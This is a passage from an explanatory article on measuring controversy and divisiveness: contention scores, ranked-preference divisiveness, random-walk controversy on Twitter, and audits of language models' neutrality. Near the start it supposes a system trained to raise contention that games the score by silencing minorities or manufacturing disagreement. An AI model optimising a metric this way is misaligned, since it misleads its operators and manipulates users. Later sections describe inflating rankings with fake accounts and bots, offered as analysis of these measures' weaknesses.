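| Opponents become supporters | 0.28 |
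| Opponents lose interest and have no stance | 0.24 |

Contention falls most when members of the smaller side stop having a view, even more than when they switch sides. If the platform infers stances from posts, it could lower the score just as much by discouraging the minority from posting, without changing anyone's mind. This would be a causal failure in the terms of Goodhart's law.

A system trained to raise contention would do best by persuading undecided people to join the smaller side. In the same example, turning 10% of all users from undecided into opponents raises contention to 0.72, while turning them into supporters raises it only to 0.56. On a question that most people have never thought about, the system could raise contention from 0.04 to 1 by persuading everyone to take a side. The measure would still be accurate, because people would really disagree, but the system would have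 created the controversy it was supposed to find.

### Can a settled question be controversial?

Dori-Hacohen and colleagues conclude that climate change is controversial among US adults but not among scientists. They distinguish this from whether it *should* be controversial. Philosophers of education have debated the second question for decades, because teachers have to decide when to teach an answer and when to present a question as open.

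On a behavioural criterion, a matter is controversial if many people disagree about it. Bertucio (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, traces this view to Charles Bailey, who in 1971 treated controversy as a social fact that can arise in any field. The criterion is attractive because teachers can apply it without deciding who is right. Declaring a question closed can itself be a way of taking sides. For example, some American teachers wanted to teach same-sex marriage as a closed question, which opponents of same-sex marriage would have seen as partisan.

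The main objection to the behavioural criterion is that it classifies too many things as controversial. Some people deny that the Holocaust happened, and Bertucio notes that in 2014 a California school asked 13- and 14-year-olds to examine whether it had. Setting a threshold for contention would solve part of this problem. If 2% of a population denies a fact, contention is at most 0.08, and a school could set its cutoff well above that. But no sensible cutoff would exclude evolution in the United States, where its contention is about 0.86.

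Under the epistemic criterion that Robert Dearden proposed in 1981, a matter is controversial only if people can hold contrary views on it without being contrary to reason. The criterion's best-known defender, Michael Hand, argues that a teacher who stays neutral on everything people dispute gives pupils the impression that agreement, not evidence, justifies a belief. In *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, Hand also applies it to moral rules. He thinks there are decisive reasons to keep promises, so presenting promise-keeping as an open question would mislead pupils. He considers eating meat controversial because the arguments on both sides are inconclusive.

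Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, finds Hand's argument about neutrality too strong. A maths teacher who sets a problem without giving the answer does not lead pupils to think there is no answer. Tillson still defends the epistemic criterion for what he calls "momentous propositions", where being wrong has serious consequences. His example is a smoker with lung cancer whose doctor never mentioned the link because the patient "never asked". Propositions about the causes of climate change seem to qualify too.

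The main objection to the epistemic criterion is that someone has to decide which views are contrary to reason. Dearden defined reason as the public knowledge, standards of criticism and methods of checking that exist at a given time. Bertucio replies that people now share no such standards in moral debates, so calling a view unreasonable only reflects what most educators, or the loudest ones, believe. If so, the epistemic criterion would be the behavioural one applied to a smaller population. Dearden recognised that serious people can disagree about whether a question is controversial, and asked whether voting or calling in experts could settle it.

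Hand is more optimistic, and thinks conscientious people have reached rational agreement on important questions in most areas of life, including morality. But in *Should we teach homosexuality as a controversial issue?* he argues that the moral status of homosexual acts is not controversial, because the objections to them are rationally indefensible. Hand may well be right, but the people who make those objections do not accept this, and this is the kind of disagreement that worries Bertucio. The collapse argument is much weaker for empirical questions, as Bertucio partly concedes. People share methods for finding out why the planet is warming, but not for deciding how much present generations should sacrifice for future ones.

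No count of opinions can express the epistemic criterion. Contention depends only on the sizes of the groups, not on their reasons. Once people found out that the real dress in The Dress was black and blue, its colour was no longer a matter for reasonable dispute, but many people still saw white and gold in the photo. Conversely, in a town where everyone eats meat and sees nothing wrong with it, contention over eating meat is 0, but Hand would still call the question controversial.

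Counting only experts helps, because their opinions are often good evidence of where the arguments stand. Tillson recommends expert consensus as a guide for teachers, who can rarely check the evidence themselves. But he also points out that Darwin may have known his theory was true when it still divided the experts. Contention among biologists would have been high then, and would not have reflected what Darwin may have known. Someone also has to choose the experts, and deciding whose judgement is reliable is itself an epistemic judgement.

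A third option is to treat disagreements between experts and the public as a separate category. The philosopher Emily Robertson does this in a classification summarised on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog. In the fullest kind of controversy, experts disagree with one another, the public is emotionally invested and matters of public concern are at stake. The other two conditions can still hold when experts agree but much of the public does not accept their view. Contention can represent this category fairly well if it is reported separately for experts and the public.

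### Language models and contested questions

An early audit of a language model used contention to test whether the model was less certain about questions that divided Americans. *Apolitical Intelligence?* describes how Jonathan Rystrøm tested Delphi in 2023 on social issues from iSideWith. The Allen Institute for AI had trained Delphi on several datasets of moral judgements by crowdworkers. Given a statement, Delphi produced probabilities for "yes", "no" and "neutral". Rystrøm measured its uncertainty by the entropy of these answers and found no relationship with contention (*p* = 0.37). The entropy was low for most questions, however contentious they were.

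Rystrøm also treated Delphi's answers as predictions of how many people would say yes. The predictions were about 11 percentage points closer to Democrats' answers than to those of all users, and about 14 points further from Republicans' answers. Eight of the 12 parties in the data differed significantly from the overall average. iSideWith's users are not a representative sample of Americans, so some of this gap could come from who uses the website.

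The first test assumes that a model should be unsure whenever the public is divided. That is reasonable for many social issues, but on evolution it would penalise a model for being confident in the correct answer. Entropy also counts a model as uncertain if it splits its probability between "yes" and "neutral", even if it gives "no" almost no chance. Rystrøm raised the broader question of whether a neutral position on climate change would follow the scientific consensus or also acknowledge sceptics.

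Developers and researchers now face the same choice when they write instructions for language models. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude models offer balanced perspectives on "controversial topics" by default, though businesses can turn this off, for example to let users practise debating. An American user who asked about evolution would get both sides under a behavioural reading of "controversial" and the scientific answer under an epistemic one.

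Researchers who test models for political bias often leave "contested" or "controversial" undefined. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to write 2,000 questions about "politically or culturally contested issues in the United States". The prompt names a population, but the model had to use its own idea of what Americans contest. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) instructs labellers to count a politician's post as controversial if it refers to a "disputed, divisive, conflictual, or contested issue". These near-synonyms give little help with borderline cases and do not specify who must disagree about the issue.

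In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) chose 20 issues on which US opinion is most divided, but included only questions of value. They would ask whether people favour carbon taxes, for example, but not whether the climate is changing. This combines the two criteria, using polls to identify disputes and the researchers' judgement to remove the factual ones. But the line between facts and values is not always clear. One of the 20 issues is whether to move police funding to social services, and many people's answers would depend on how they expect this to affect crime.

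*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) takes the opposite approach to the authority of official bodies. It used three language models to check answers to politically sensitive questions, including questions about sovereignty disputes, for signs that the answers were not pluralistic. One sign was the misuse of international authority as settled proof. That makes sense for a border dispute, where a court's ruling may not end the political disagreement. But if the same check were applied to climate change, a model could mistake a justified appeal to the scientific consensus for a failure of pluralism.

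A rule based on public opinion would also let campaigners change a model's answers. Suppose a developer has a model present both sides whenever contention is above 0.5. A campaign that increases the share of people who deny an established fact from 2% to 15% raises contention from 0.08 to 0.51, and the model begins to treat the fact as open to debate, even though the evidence has not changed. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gives vaccines as an example of a topic that can move from apparent scientific consensus into political dispute. It also found that OpenAI's written rules for its models, which tell them to "assume an objective point of view", leave so much room for interpretation that different OpenAI models handle neutrality differently.

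## Divisiveness in rankings of policy proposals

Contention is calculated separately for each question, and only from which side each person takes. Some online platforms collect more detailed answers by asking people to rank a list of policy proposals or to choose between two at a time. The usual aim is to find the most popular proposals, as in an election, but the same answers can also help find the ones that divide people most, which a city council might want to debate before it acts.

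A proposal's popularity doesn't show whether it is divisive. A proposal in the middle of the overall ranking may be one that nobody cares much about, or one that half the people ranked first and the other half ranked last. *Understanding Political Divisiveness using Online Participation data* (Navarrete, Macedo and colleagues, 2022) proposes a measure called divisiveness to tell these cases apart.

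### From Borda scores to divisiveness

The calculation starts with a popularity score. The simplest is the Borda score, which also appears in the training of language models on human preferences. A person who ranks six proposals gives five points to the first, four to the second, and so on down to zero. A proposal's Borda score is its average number of points divided by five, so it runs from 0 (last for everyone) to 1 (first for everyone). It also equals the share of head-to-head comparisons that the proposal wins.

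The divisiveness of a proposal *a* takes three steps:

1. Choose another proposal *b*, and split people into those who prefer *a* to *b* and those who prefer *b* to *a*.
2. Calculate *a*'s Borda score within each group and take the difference, ignoring its sign. If everyone is in the same group, the difference counts as 0.
3. Repeat this for every other proposal and average the differences.

With *m* proposals, and *s* for the Borda score within a group, the formula is:

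*divisiveness*(*a*) = (1/(*m* − 1)) × Σ |*s*(*a*, among those who prefer *a* to *b*) − *s*(*a*, among those who prefer *b* to *a*)|

The sum runs over all other proposals *b*. Because people's answers define the groups, the platform does not need to know anyone's age, income or party. Endriss (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Measuring Divisiveness of Proposals under Ranked Preferences*, remarks that this choice of groups "may seem somewhat arbitrary", but it keeps the calculation manageable. Ten people can be split into two groups in 511 ways, and the number roughly doubles with each extra person, whereas this method needs only one split for each proposal *b*.

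### One dissenter or an even split

Colley, Grandi and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation*, extended the measure to account for the sizes of the groups. If a share *p* of people prefer *a* to *b* and a share *q* prefer *b* to *a*, they multiply the difference in scores by (4*pq*)^α before averaging, where α is between 0 and 1. The term 4*pq* is the contention over the question "*a* or *b*?". At α = 0 the weight is always 1, which gives the original measure, and at α = 1 the weight equals the contention.

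Their example has ten people and six proposals:

| People | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | *c, a, d, f, e, b* |
| 4 | *b, a, d, f, e, c* |
| 5 | *b, e, d, f, a, c* |

Nine people put *b* first and one puts it last. The same nine people prefer *b* to every other proposal, so its score is always 1 among them and 0 for the other person. Its divisiveness is 1 at α = 0. At α = 1, each difference in score has a weight of 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36, so its divisiveness is 0.36.

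Five people rank *a* second and the other five rank it fifth. Comparing *a* with *d*, *e* or *f* splits the population in half. *a* scores 0.8 in one half and 0.2 in the other, a difference of 0.6. Comparing *a* with *b* or *c* separates one person from the other nine, and the difference is only 0.33.

| Proposal | Divisiveness at α = 0 | Divisiveness at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *b* and *c* (one person against nine) | 1 | 0.36 |
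| *a* and *e* (five against five) | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| *d* and *f* (same place for everyone) | 0 | 0 |

The most divisive proposals are those with a lone dissenter when α = 0 and those that split the population in half when α = 1. The order changes at about α = 0.86.

Choosing α means judging how much a minority's objections should count. At α = 0, one person in a million who puts a popular proposal last can make it maximally divisive. This sensitivity can be useful, because a plan to close a bus route may be popular with everyone except the few people who depend on the bus, and a council might want to hear from them before it decides. But the lone dissenter could also be a prankster, and the rankings cannot show the difference. At α = 1, a minority of 1% gets a weight of only 0.04, so even its strongest objections barely affect the result. Someone who reads a list of "the most divisive proposals"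 cannot tell from it how much weight minorities were given.

With α = 1, the formula is closely related to a measure of polarisation that the economists Joan-Maria Esteban and Debraj Ray published in 1994. They argued that inequality measures miss polarisation because these measures do not properly account for group size. In their view, two large camps make a society more polarised than a few outliers do.

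In *Selecting the Most Conflicting Pair of Candidates*, Delemazure, Janeczko and colleagues (2024) looked for the two candidates who divide voters most, and found a similar trade-off between how evenly voters split over a pair and how far apart they rank the two. They tested several rules on rankings of the 11 candidates in the 2017 French presidential election, from an online poll with 5,755 usable responses. A rule that gives more weight to an even split chose a far-left and a far-right candidate. One that gives more weight to distance replaced the far-left candidate with the Socialist. They explain that voters have stronger preferences about well-known candidates, even when they split less evenly over them.

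### Why rank variance gives a different order

A more familiar way to measure disagreement is rank variance, the variance of the places people give a proposal. If a share *p* of people put a proposal in one place and the remaining share *q* put it *g* places lower, its rank variance is *pqg*². So for a proposal that one group puts first and the other puts last, rank variance shrinks as the smaller group does, while divisiveness at α = 0 stays at 1 as long as both groups have members.

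In the ten-person example, the rank variance of *b* is 0.9 × 0.1 × 5² = 2.25, and that of *a* is 0.5 × 0.5 × 3² = 2.25. If one person joins each of the two larger groups, the rank variance of *a* stays at 2.25 while that of *b* falls to 1.91, because the lone dissenter is now a smaller share of the population. Rank variance then puts *a* above *b*, whereas divisiveness at α = 0 still puts *b* above *a*, with scores of 1 and 0.49.

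Colley and colleagues give a separate 22-person example to make this point, but it contains an arithmetic error. They report a divisiveness of 0.037 for a proposal whose correct value is 0.154. With the correct value, the two measures put the proposals in the same order. Their simulations do support the general point, since the two orderings agreed fairly well with only a few proposals and less well as the number grew.

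Endriss identifies a stranger problem with rank variance. Suppose one person ranks five proposals *a, b, c, d, e* and another ranks them *b, a, d, c, e*. Both put *e* last, so its rank variance is 0, while the other four proposals each have a rank variance of 0.25. Then 120 more people join, one for each possible ranking of the five. As a group, the newcomers treat every proposal alike, so they should not change which is the most divisive. But *e*, which the original pair ranked the same, now has the highest rank variance, at 2.03, compared with 2.01 for *a* and *b* and 1.98 for *c* and *d*. This happens because the newcomers bring every proposal's average place close to third, and the original pair's rankings of *e*, both fifth, are together the furthest from that average.

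### The 2022 elections in France and Brazil

In a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Navarrete and colleagues tested their measure on two websites they launched shortly before the 2022 presidential elections in France and Brazil. The French site offered 120 proposals from the 12 candidates' programmes, and the Brazilian site offered 67 from six candidates. Neither site showed which candidate had made a proposal. Participants approved or rejected a few proposals at a time, then ranked some of those they had approved. Some Brazilian participants instead chose between two proposals at a time.

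Fewer than 2,000 people took part in France and about 750 in Brazil. They were volunteers, mostly male, highly educated and left-wing. In the French data, 690 participants placed themselves on the left and 154 on the right. Navarrete and colleagues therefore present the results as a test of the method, not as representative of either electorate.

The table shows the two most divisive proposals in each country, using the original measure with no weighting for group size. Popularity is the share of comparisons that a proposal won.

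| Proposal | Divisiveness | Place by popularity |
|---|---|---|
| France: set up an assembly to create a Sixth Republic | 53.6% | 11th of 120 |
| France: do not send French soldiers to Ukraine | 53.2% | 89th of 120 |
| Brazil: abolish the ceiling on public spending | 70.7% | 41st of 67 |
| Brazil: privatise more state-owned companies | 67.8% | 52nd of 67 |

Divisiveness had almost no correlation with popularity in France and only a weak one in Brazil, so it added information that a popularity ranking leaves out. In some cases it clearly reflected a political divide. The Brazilian privatisation proposal won 74.9% of its comparisons among right-wing participants and 12% among left-wing ones. But in general, a proposal's divisiveness score was only loosely related to how much it divided people by politics, age, sex, education or location. Navarrete and colleagues conclude that divisiveness has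 many dimensions, but much of the score could also be noise.

There are several reasons to take the second possibility seriously. The first is that divisiveness is well above zero even when people rank proposals at random. People who prefer *a* to *b* are more likely to have put *a* near the top, so splitting them by that preference creates a gap in *a*'s score. If every ranking of *m* proposals is equally common, each proposal has a divisiveness of (*m* + 1)/(3(*m* − 1)). This is 1 for two proposals, 0.67 for three and 0.5 for five, and approaches a third for long lists. (Colley and colleagues give the value as 1/(*m* − 1), which is correct only for two proposals.)

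In France, people ranked only a few proposals on each screen. If everyone had ranked a given proposal just once, in a random list of five, its divisiveness would have been about 50%. The five highest scores in France ranged from 50.6% to 53.6%. Some people ranked the same proposal on several screens, which lowers the score expected by chance, but the scores alone do not show that these proposals divided people into opposing groups. The higher scores in Brazil do not show that Brazilians were more divided either, because random choices between two proposals push the score towards 100%.

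The method also left out the strongest form of disagreement. French participants ranked only proposals they had approved, so someone who rejected a proposal outright had no effect on its divisiveness. If half the participants wanted to ban burkinis at public swimming pools and half were appalled by the idea, the score would depend only on how high a priority the ban was for its supporters. Navarrete and colleagues left out the approval votes because proposals that nearly everyone approves or rejects cannot split people into groups, and because these votes would have supplied about 90% of the comparisons. The resulting score measures only disagreement about priorities, whereas their stated aim was to find proposals that some groups support and others oppose.

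The divisiveness ranking also depends on how popularity is scored. As a check, Navarrete and colleagues repeated the analysis with Elo, the rating system for chess players. They compared the two orderings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The popularity rankings were nearly identical, with a tau of 0.93 in France and 0.97 in Brazil, but the divisiveness rankings were unrelated, with a tau of −0.09 and −0.01. This casts doubt on whether either divisiveness ranking shows what divides the participants.

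Endriss shows that a small adjustment to the Borda score can change which proposals are rated most divisive. With four proposals, the score normally gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Giving the last-ranked proposal a tiny fraction of a point instead of 0 need not change who wins an election, but in one four-person example it reduces the set of most divisive proposals from all four to two. The arguments for using the Borda score to choose winners therefore do not justify using it to measure divisiveness.

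### Deleting comparisons and adding participants

Nobody can be expected to compare all 7,140 possible pairs of 120 proposals, so a real platform has to work with incomplete data. Colley and colleagues simulated this for groups of 100 people with up to 18 proposals, deleting comparisons at random and checking how far the divisiveness ranking moved from the one based on complete data. They averaged the results over 100 groups for each setting. Keeping tau at 0.5 or above required roughly 20% of the comparisons for four proposals, 70% for ten and 90% for eighteen.

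The French data contained roughly 2% of the comparisons that the participants could have made. The simulation may be too pessimistic about these data, because many more people took part in France and each pair of proposals still received about 30 judgements on average. But Navarrete and colleagues found the same weakness in their own data, where the divisiveness ranking needed between 7.5 and 20 times as many comparisons as the popularity ranking to stabilise, depending on the test.

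They also tried removing one proposal at a time. In France, 87.7% of positions in the popularity ranking shifted by no more than about four places, compared with only 33.9% in the divisiveness ranking, although the top proposal there kept its place. Part of the gap may come from the method, since they averaged only the popularity ranking over 30 random samples of the data.

Someone can change the ranking more efficiently by adding fake participants. Colley and colleagues tested a simple strategy in which every fake participant copies the overall popularity ranking, but half move the target proposal to the top and half move it to the bottom. With eight proposals and 100 people who ranked them at random, about 35 fake participants were enough to make the least divisive proposal the most divisive. It took more when people's rankings were similar.

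The attacker needs to know only the popularity ranking, which the French site showed to its users. Navarrete and colleagues report cyberattacks on the project and removed 57 suspicious participants in France and 37 in Brazil. Removing them barely changed the popularity ranking, but the divisiveness ranking is more fragile, so the attacks could still have affected it.

In the worst case, far fewer fake participants are needed. If 1,000 people all put the same proposal first, its divisiveness is 0. One new account that puts it last raises its divisiveness to 1 at α = 0, but only to 0.004 at α = 1. A higher α therefore reduces the effect of a single troll, but it reduces the effect of a single sincere objector equally.

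Real participants can also manipulate the score. In a four-person example from Colley and colleagues, one person's honest ranking is *a, c, b, d*. Submitting *c, a, d, b* instead raises the divisiveness of *b* from 0.30 to 0.70 and makes it the most divisive of the four proposals. People would have a reason to do this if a platform used the divisiveness ranking to decide which proposals deserve a public debate.

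The incentives of a platform that tried to reduce divisiveness would depend on α. Suppose 70 people out of 100 put a proposal first and 30 put it last. If 20 of the 30 change their minds and put it first, its divisiveness falls from 0.84 to 0.36 at α = 1 but stays at 1 at α = 0. With α = 0, winning over opponents doesn't reduce divisiveness until every one of them has been won over, so the platform would do better to make all 30 object less strongly.

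### Choosing which comparisons people see

The operator of a platform has an even easier way to change the result, because it decides which proposals people compare. In the ten-person example, the divisiveness of *a* is 0.49 at α = 0 when people compare it with all five other proposals. Suppose the platform asks people to compare *a* only with *b* and *c*, and scores it by the share of these comparisons it wins. Everyone places *a* between *b* and *c*, so it wins half the comparisons in every group, and its divisiveness is 0. If the platform instead asks people to compare *a* only with *d*, *e* and *f*, half of them prefer *a* every time and the other half never do. Averaged over those three comparisons, its divisiveness is 1.

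The platform can therefore move *a* from the lowest possible score to the highest without changing anyone's opinion or adding fake votes. It could also do this by accident, for example by showing people only proposals on the same theme, or by learning to show the comparisons that people answer most often. Choosing comparisons at random would prevent this kind of steering. But the deletions in the simulations by Colley and colleagues were also random, so a platform would still need to collect a large share of the possible comparisons, or show that its ranking stays stable when it leaves some out.

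## Random-walk controversy in Twitter networks

Votes and rankings show what people think of an item, but not whose opinions they pay attention to. Two topics can split a site's users equally, even if people share only their own side's posts on one topic and both sides' posts on the other. Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Controversy on Social Media*, proposed random-walk controversy, a measure that can tell such topics apart using retweets, which are reposts of other people's messages on Twitter (now X).

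### From retweets to a score

The calculation starts with a topic, such as the speech that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave to the US Congress in March 2015. Opposing sides often use different hashtags, so the method takes one hashtag, here #netanyahuspeech, and adds the 20 that appear in the most similar tweets. For this speech they included both #istandwithisrael and #shutupbibi. The rest takes three steps:

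1. Build a network of the users who tweeted about the topic. Two users get a link if there are at least two retweets between them, in either direction, under the same hashtag. A single retweet turned out to be too weak a sign of agreement.
2. Cut the network in two. A program called METIS divides the users into two large groups with as few links as possible between them. These are the presumed sides, X and Y.
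3. Run random walks. Each walk starts from a random user on a randomly chosen side and follows a random link at each step. It stops at the first well-connected user it reaches, on either side. These users stand for the voices that people on each side hear most.

The score compares walks that ended on the side where they began with walks that crossed over:

*random-walk controversy* = *P*(X→X) × *P*(Y→Y) − *P*(Y→X) × *P*(X→Y)

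*P*(X→Y) is the probability that a walk began on side X, given that it ended on side Y. If 90% of the walks that end on each side also began there, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.80. If half did, the score is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0. Since every walk began on one side or the other, the formula simplifies to *P*(X→X) + *P*(Y→Y) − 1. The score is 1 if no walk crosses and negative if most do.

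The method doesn't need the text of the tweets, so it works in any language and on topics nobody has studied before. But it assumes there are exactly two sides, and METIS returns two groups however many sides a topic has. In a network of tweets about gun control, earlier researchers had identified gun-rights advocates, gun-control supporters and moderates, but the method merged the last two.

The random-walk measure also assumes that a link means agreement. That is reasonable for most retweets, and Garimella and colleagues left out retweets with an added comment. They also tried a network of who mentions whom, but it had too few links, and people often mention opponents. But even a retweet network can split for reasons unrelated to disagreement. If people discuss a conference in English and Japanese under the same hashtag, few will retweet posts they can't read, and the topic may get a high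 score although nobody disagrees.

### Tests on labelled topics

Garimella and colleagues tested random-walk controversy on 20 topics from 2015. They considered ten controversial, including a ban on beef in India and the riots in Baltimore, and ten uncontroversial, including Mother's Day and the film *Jurassic World*. They compared the measure with four other network measures, two of their own and two from earlier research. Random-walk controversy separated the two groups of topics best, while the two earlier measures barely separated them.

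The variance of the tweets' sentiment, a measure that ignores the network, also separated the controversial topics from the others. With sentiment scored from −4 to 4, the variance was at least 2 for the controversial topics and at most 1.5 for the others. But the software that scored the sentiment was reliable only in English.

The team then tried random-walk controversy on seven networks that other researchers had already labelled.

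| Network | Earlier label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets about the 2010 US midterm elections | Controversial | 0.77 |
| Tweets about gun control | Controversial | 0.70 |
| Tweets about two Brazilian football teams | Controversial | 0.67 |
| US political blogs | Controversial | 0.42 |
| Facebook ties at a Brazilian university | Not controversial | 0.35 |
| Tweets about two New York sports teams | Not controversial | 0.34 |
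| Members of a karate club | Controversial | 0.11 |

The order is right except for the karate club, which has only 34 members and may be too small for random walks. But the gap between the political blogs and the university is narrow. When Garimella and colleagues applied the measure to 924 trending hashtags, most scored around zero. Those they singled out as controversial included #nationalfriedchickenday (0.39), where meat eaters argued with vegetarians, and a football match (0.31). The match scored lower than both networks in the table that earlier researchers had labelled uncontroversial.

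A later attempt to repeat the main test found little difference between the average scores of controversial and uncontroversial topics. Emamgholizadeh, Nourizade and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Quantifying Controversy of Social Network Debates Using Attributed Networks*, ran the published code on the same 20 retweet networks. The controversial topics averaged 0.643 and the uncontroversial ones 0.642. The two highest scores, both above 0.96, belonged to uncontroversial topics, and only five of the ten highest-scoring topics were controversial, which is no better than chance. The replication was inexact because they used the code's default settings and only half of the Mother's Day network. They were also promoting a rival measure, though it did no better on these networks.

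### Finding two sides in random noise

Uncontroversial topics can score high partly because METIS searches for the division with the fewest links across it, and even a random network has some divisions that few links cross. If 1,000 people are randomly joined into 500 pairs, an algorithm can put both members of every pair on the same side, so that no link crosses and the two sides look completely separate. Assigning people to sides by coin flip would cut about half of the links.

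A division with few crossing links is harder to find when people have more links, but the algorithm has many possible divisions to choose from. Even 20 people can form two equal groups in 92,378 ways. Choosing the division with the fewest crossing links also selects for chance, as in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

Salloum, Chen and Kivelä (2021), in *Separating Polarization from Noise*, tested eight scores that cut a network in two, including random-walk controversy. The scores measure structural polarisation, the paper's term for the separation between two groups in a network rather than the spread of opinions. None of the eight was reliably zero on random networks with no built-in groups, and the scores were highest when users had few links. One score reached zero only when users had about ten links each, whereas the real Twitter networks in the study averaged about three.

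Random-walk controversy also depended on the size of the network, because Salloum and colleagues used ten well-connected users on each side regardless of size. A walk reaches one of these users sooner in a small network than in a large one, often before leaving its own side, so where it began matters more. Using the best-connected 1% of each side removed the effect of size, but not the effect of having few links.

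Salloum and colleagues then shuffled real networks, keeping each user's number of links but choosing at random whom the links led to, and divided each shuffled network again. A network about a debate between British party leaders scored 0.57 before shuffling and 0.27 on average afterwards, so almost half of its score came from the number and distribution of its links. A Finnish network about a law on transgender people scored 0.68, lower than the average of 0.74 for its shuffled versions. Salloum and colleagues attribute the high scores of shuffled networks to users with very many links, because a walk that starts near such a user tends to end there before it can cross to the other side.

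They correct for this by subtracting the average score of the shuffled networks from the score of the real one. The British debate then scores 0.30 and the Finnish law −0.06. They tested this on 203 Twitter networks, 47% of which they or Garimella's team had labelled as polarised. They measured accuracy by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Before the correction, random-walk controversy had a coefficient of 0.34, so a randomly chosen polarised network outscored an unpolarised one about 67% of the time. The best of the eight scores reached 0.53.

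The correction raised the coefficients by 38% to 220%. Every corrected score did better than the best uncorrected one, so correcting for noise mattered more than the choice of formula. Two simple scores, which compare the links within the sides to the links between them, were among the most accurate.

Most of the evidence comes from the 2019 Finnish parliamentary election, which was the subject of 183 of the 203 networks. A researcher labelled those networks after reading samples of the tweets, and counted any network with "election" in a hashtag as polarised. The correction also can't show why two groups exist. The conference with English and Japanese tweets would still score high after the correction, because its division is real, though unrelated to disagreement.

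### Choosing links that lower the score

Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues, who invented random-walk controversy, also used it as an objective. In *Reducing Controversy by Connecting Opposing Views* (2016), they asked which new links would lower a network's score most. A new link forms when one user starts to retweet another, for example because the platform recommended the other user's posts.

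Trying every possible link would take too long. The network for the Indian beef ban had only 1,610 users, but about 2.6 million links were possible. So the algorithm considers only the best-connected users on each side. For every pair from opposite sides, it calculates how much the score would fall if either user retweeted the other. It then recommends the links that would lower the score most.

The reason for favouring well-connected users is easiest to see in a simplified network with two leaders, each with a very large number of followers. The followers retweet only their own leader, and the leaders retweet nobody. This paper uses a version of the score in which walks can continue past a leader and sometimes restart on the side where they began. If a walk continues with probability 0.85 at each step, the score is about 0.92. The table shows the effect of adding one link.

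| New link | Score |
|---|---|
| A leader retweets the other leader | 0.51 |
| A leader retweets a follower of the other leader | 0.53 |
| A follower retweets the other leader | 0.92 |
| A follower retweets a follower of the other leader | 0.92 |

A link from a leader has a large effect because every follower's walk passes through that leader, while a link from one of thousands of followers changes only the walks that start from that follower. Real networks have a less simple structure, but on ten Twitter networks, links between randomly chosen well-connected users lowered the score more than links involving less connected ones.

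This advice depends on where the score's random walks stop. Under the original definition, a walk stops at the first well-connected user it reaches, so it would never follow a link from one leader to the other. The link that works best under one version of the score would therefore have no effect under the other, although both are meant to measure the same thing.

Another problem is that people may refuse the recommended links. For a network about Barack Obama's health-care law, the algorithm proposed that Mitt Romney, Obama's opponent in the 2012 election, retweet Obama, and that Obama retweet Romney's running mate, Paul Ryan.

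Garimella and colleagues therefore multiplied each link's effect by the probability that the user would accept it. A link that lowers the score by 0.10 but has a 1% chance of acceptance is worth 0.001, less than the 0.002 for a link that lowers it by 0.02 and has a 10% chance. To estimate these probabilities, they placed each user on a scale from −1 to 1, according to how quickly random walks from that user reached each side's well-connected users. They then calculated from past data how often users at one point on the scale retweeted users at another after seeing their posts.

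With this correction, the algorithm chose less famous people who had more in common. Their typical number of followers fell from about 50,700 to 36,200, and the overlap between the two users' retweeters rose from 2.9% to 6.3%. The estimates are probably still too optimistic, because they assume that people see everything posted by the accounts they follow, and because someone who already follows an opponent is likely to be more receptive than someone who is recommended the opponent's posts. One of the corrected suggestions for the gun-control network linked a gun-control organisation with a conservative radio host, and it is hard to imagine either endorsing the other.

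### Lower scores without changed opinions

Garimella and colleagues added the recommended links to the network on a computer and recalculated the score, keeping the two sides and the list of well-connected users fixed. No users received the recommendations, and the calculation didn't model opinions. Finding out whether new links bring people closer together would take an experiment, or at least a model of how people's opinions respond to those of their neighbours in a network.

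Even if people accepted the links, the score could fall for reasons other than agreement. In the network with two leaders, one leader could retweet the other twice to ridicule them, and the score would drop from 0.92 to 0.51 while thousands of followers behaved as before. This would be a causal Goodhart failure, because the system would change the links that normally accompany agreement without producing agreement.

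The score can also fall because different people join the conversation. In Venezuelan political tweets from 2013, it dropped on the day the government announced the death of President Hugo Chávez, when people in many countries retweeted the news. It rose again as the government and the opposition fought over the coming election. The drop may partly reflect shared shock, but foreigners joining the conversation could have caused it even if no Venezuelan had changed their mind.

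More activity of any kind can also lower random-walk controversy, because the score tends to be lower in networks with more links. Salloum and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that showing people opposing views on social media could make them more polarised. Bail's team did not use a network score. If they had used random-walk controversy, the extra activity caused by the experiment might have lowered the score, and they could have concluded the opposite.

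Researchers still use the measure. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to measure the separation of like-minded groups, including this one, and describes adding links as a way to minimise it. They interpret a high score as a sign that people see mostly like-minded users, without comparing it to the score of a random network. One of the newer variants they describe is 1 minus the share of steps that change sides in a random walk of fixed length. If links ignored the two sides, about half of the steps would change sides, so this variant would give about 0.5 for a network with no division.

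Their formula also differs from the original because, like Salloum and colleagues, they condition the probabilities on where a walk starts instead of where it ends. The two definitions give the same score if the sides are alike, but not if one side has much more popular leaders. Suppose 1,000 walks start on each side. If all the walks from X and 800 of those from Y end on side X, the original definition gives a score of 0.56 and the newer one gives 0.20.

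Wang and colleagues list several unsolved problems with measures of this kind. The measures can't show whether a platform's algorithm or its users' own choices separated the sides, and most studies look at one platform although people use several. Bots and organised campaigns can also distort the results. For example, suppose two sides of 1,000 users each retweet only their own leaders, so random-walk controversy is 1 under the original definition. Someone then creates 500 fake accounts that retweet both sides' leaders equally, and METIS puts half of these accounts on each side. A tenth of the walks from each side now cross to the other, and the score falls to 0.80, although every real user still retweets only their own side.

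## A feed that minimises disagreement between connected users

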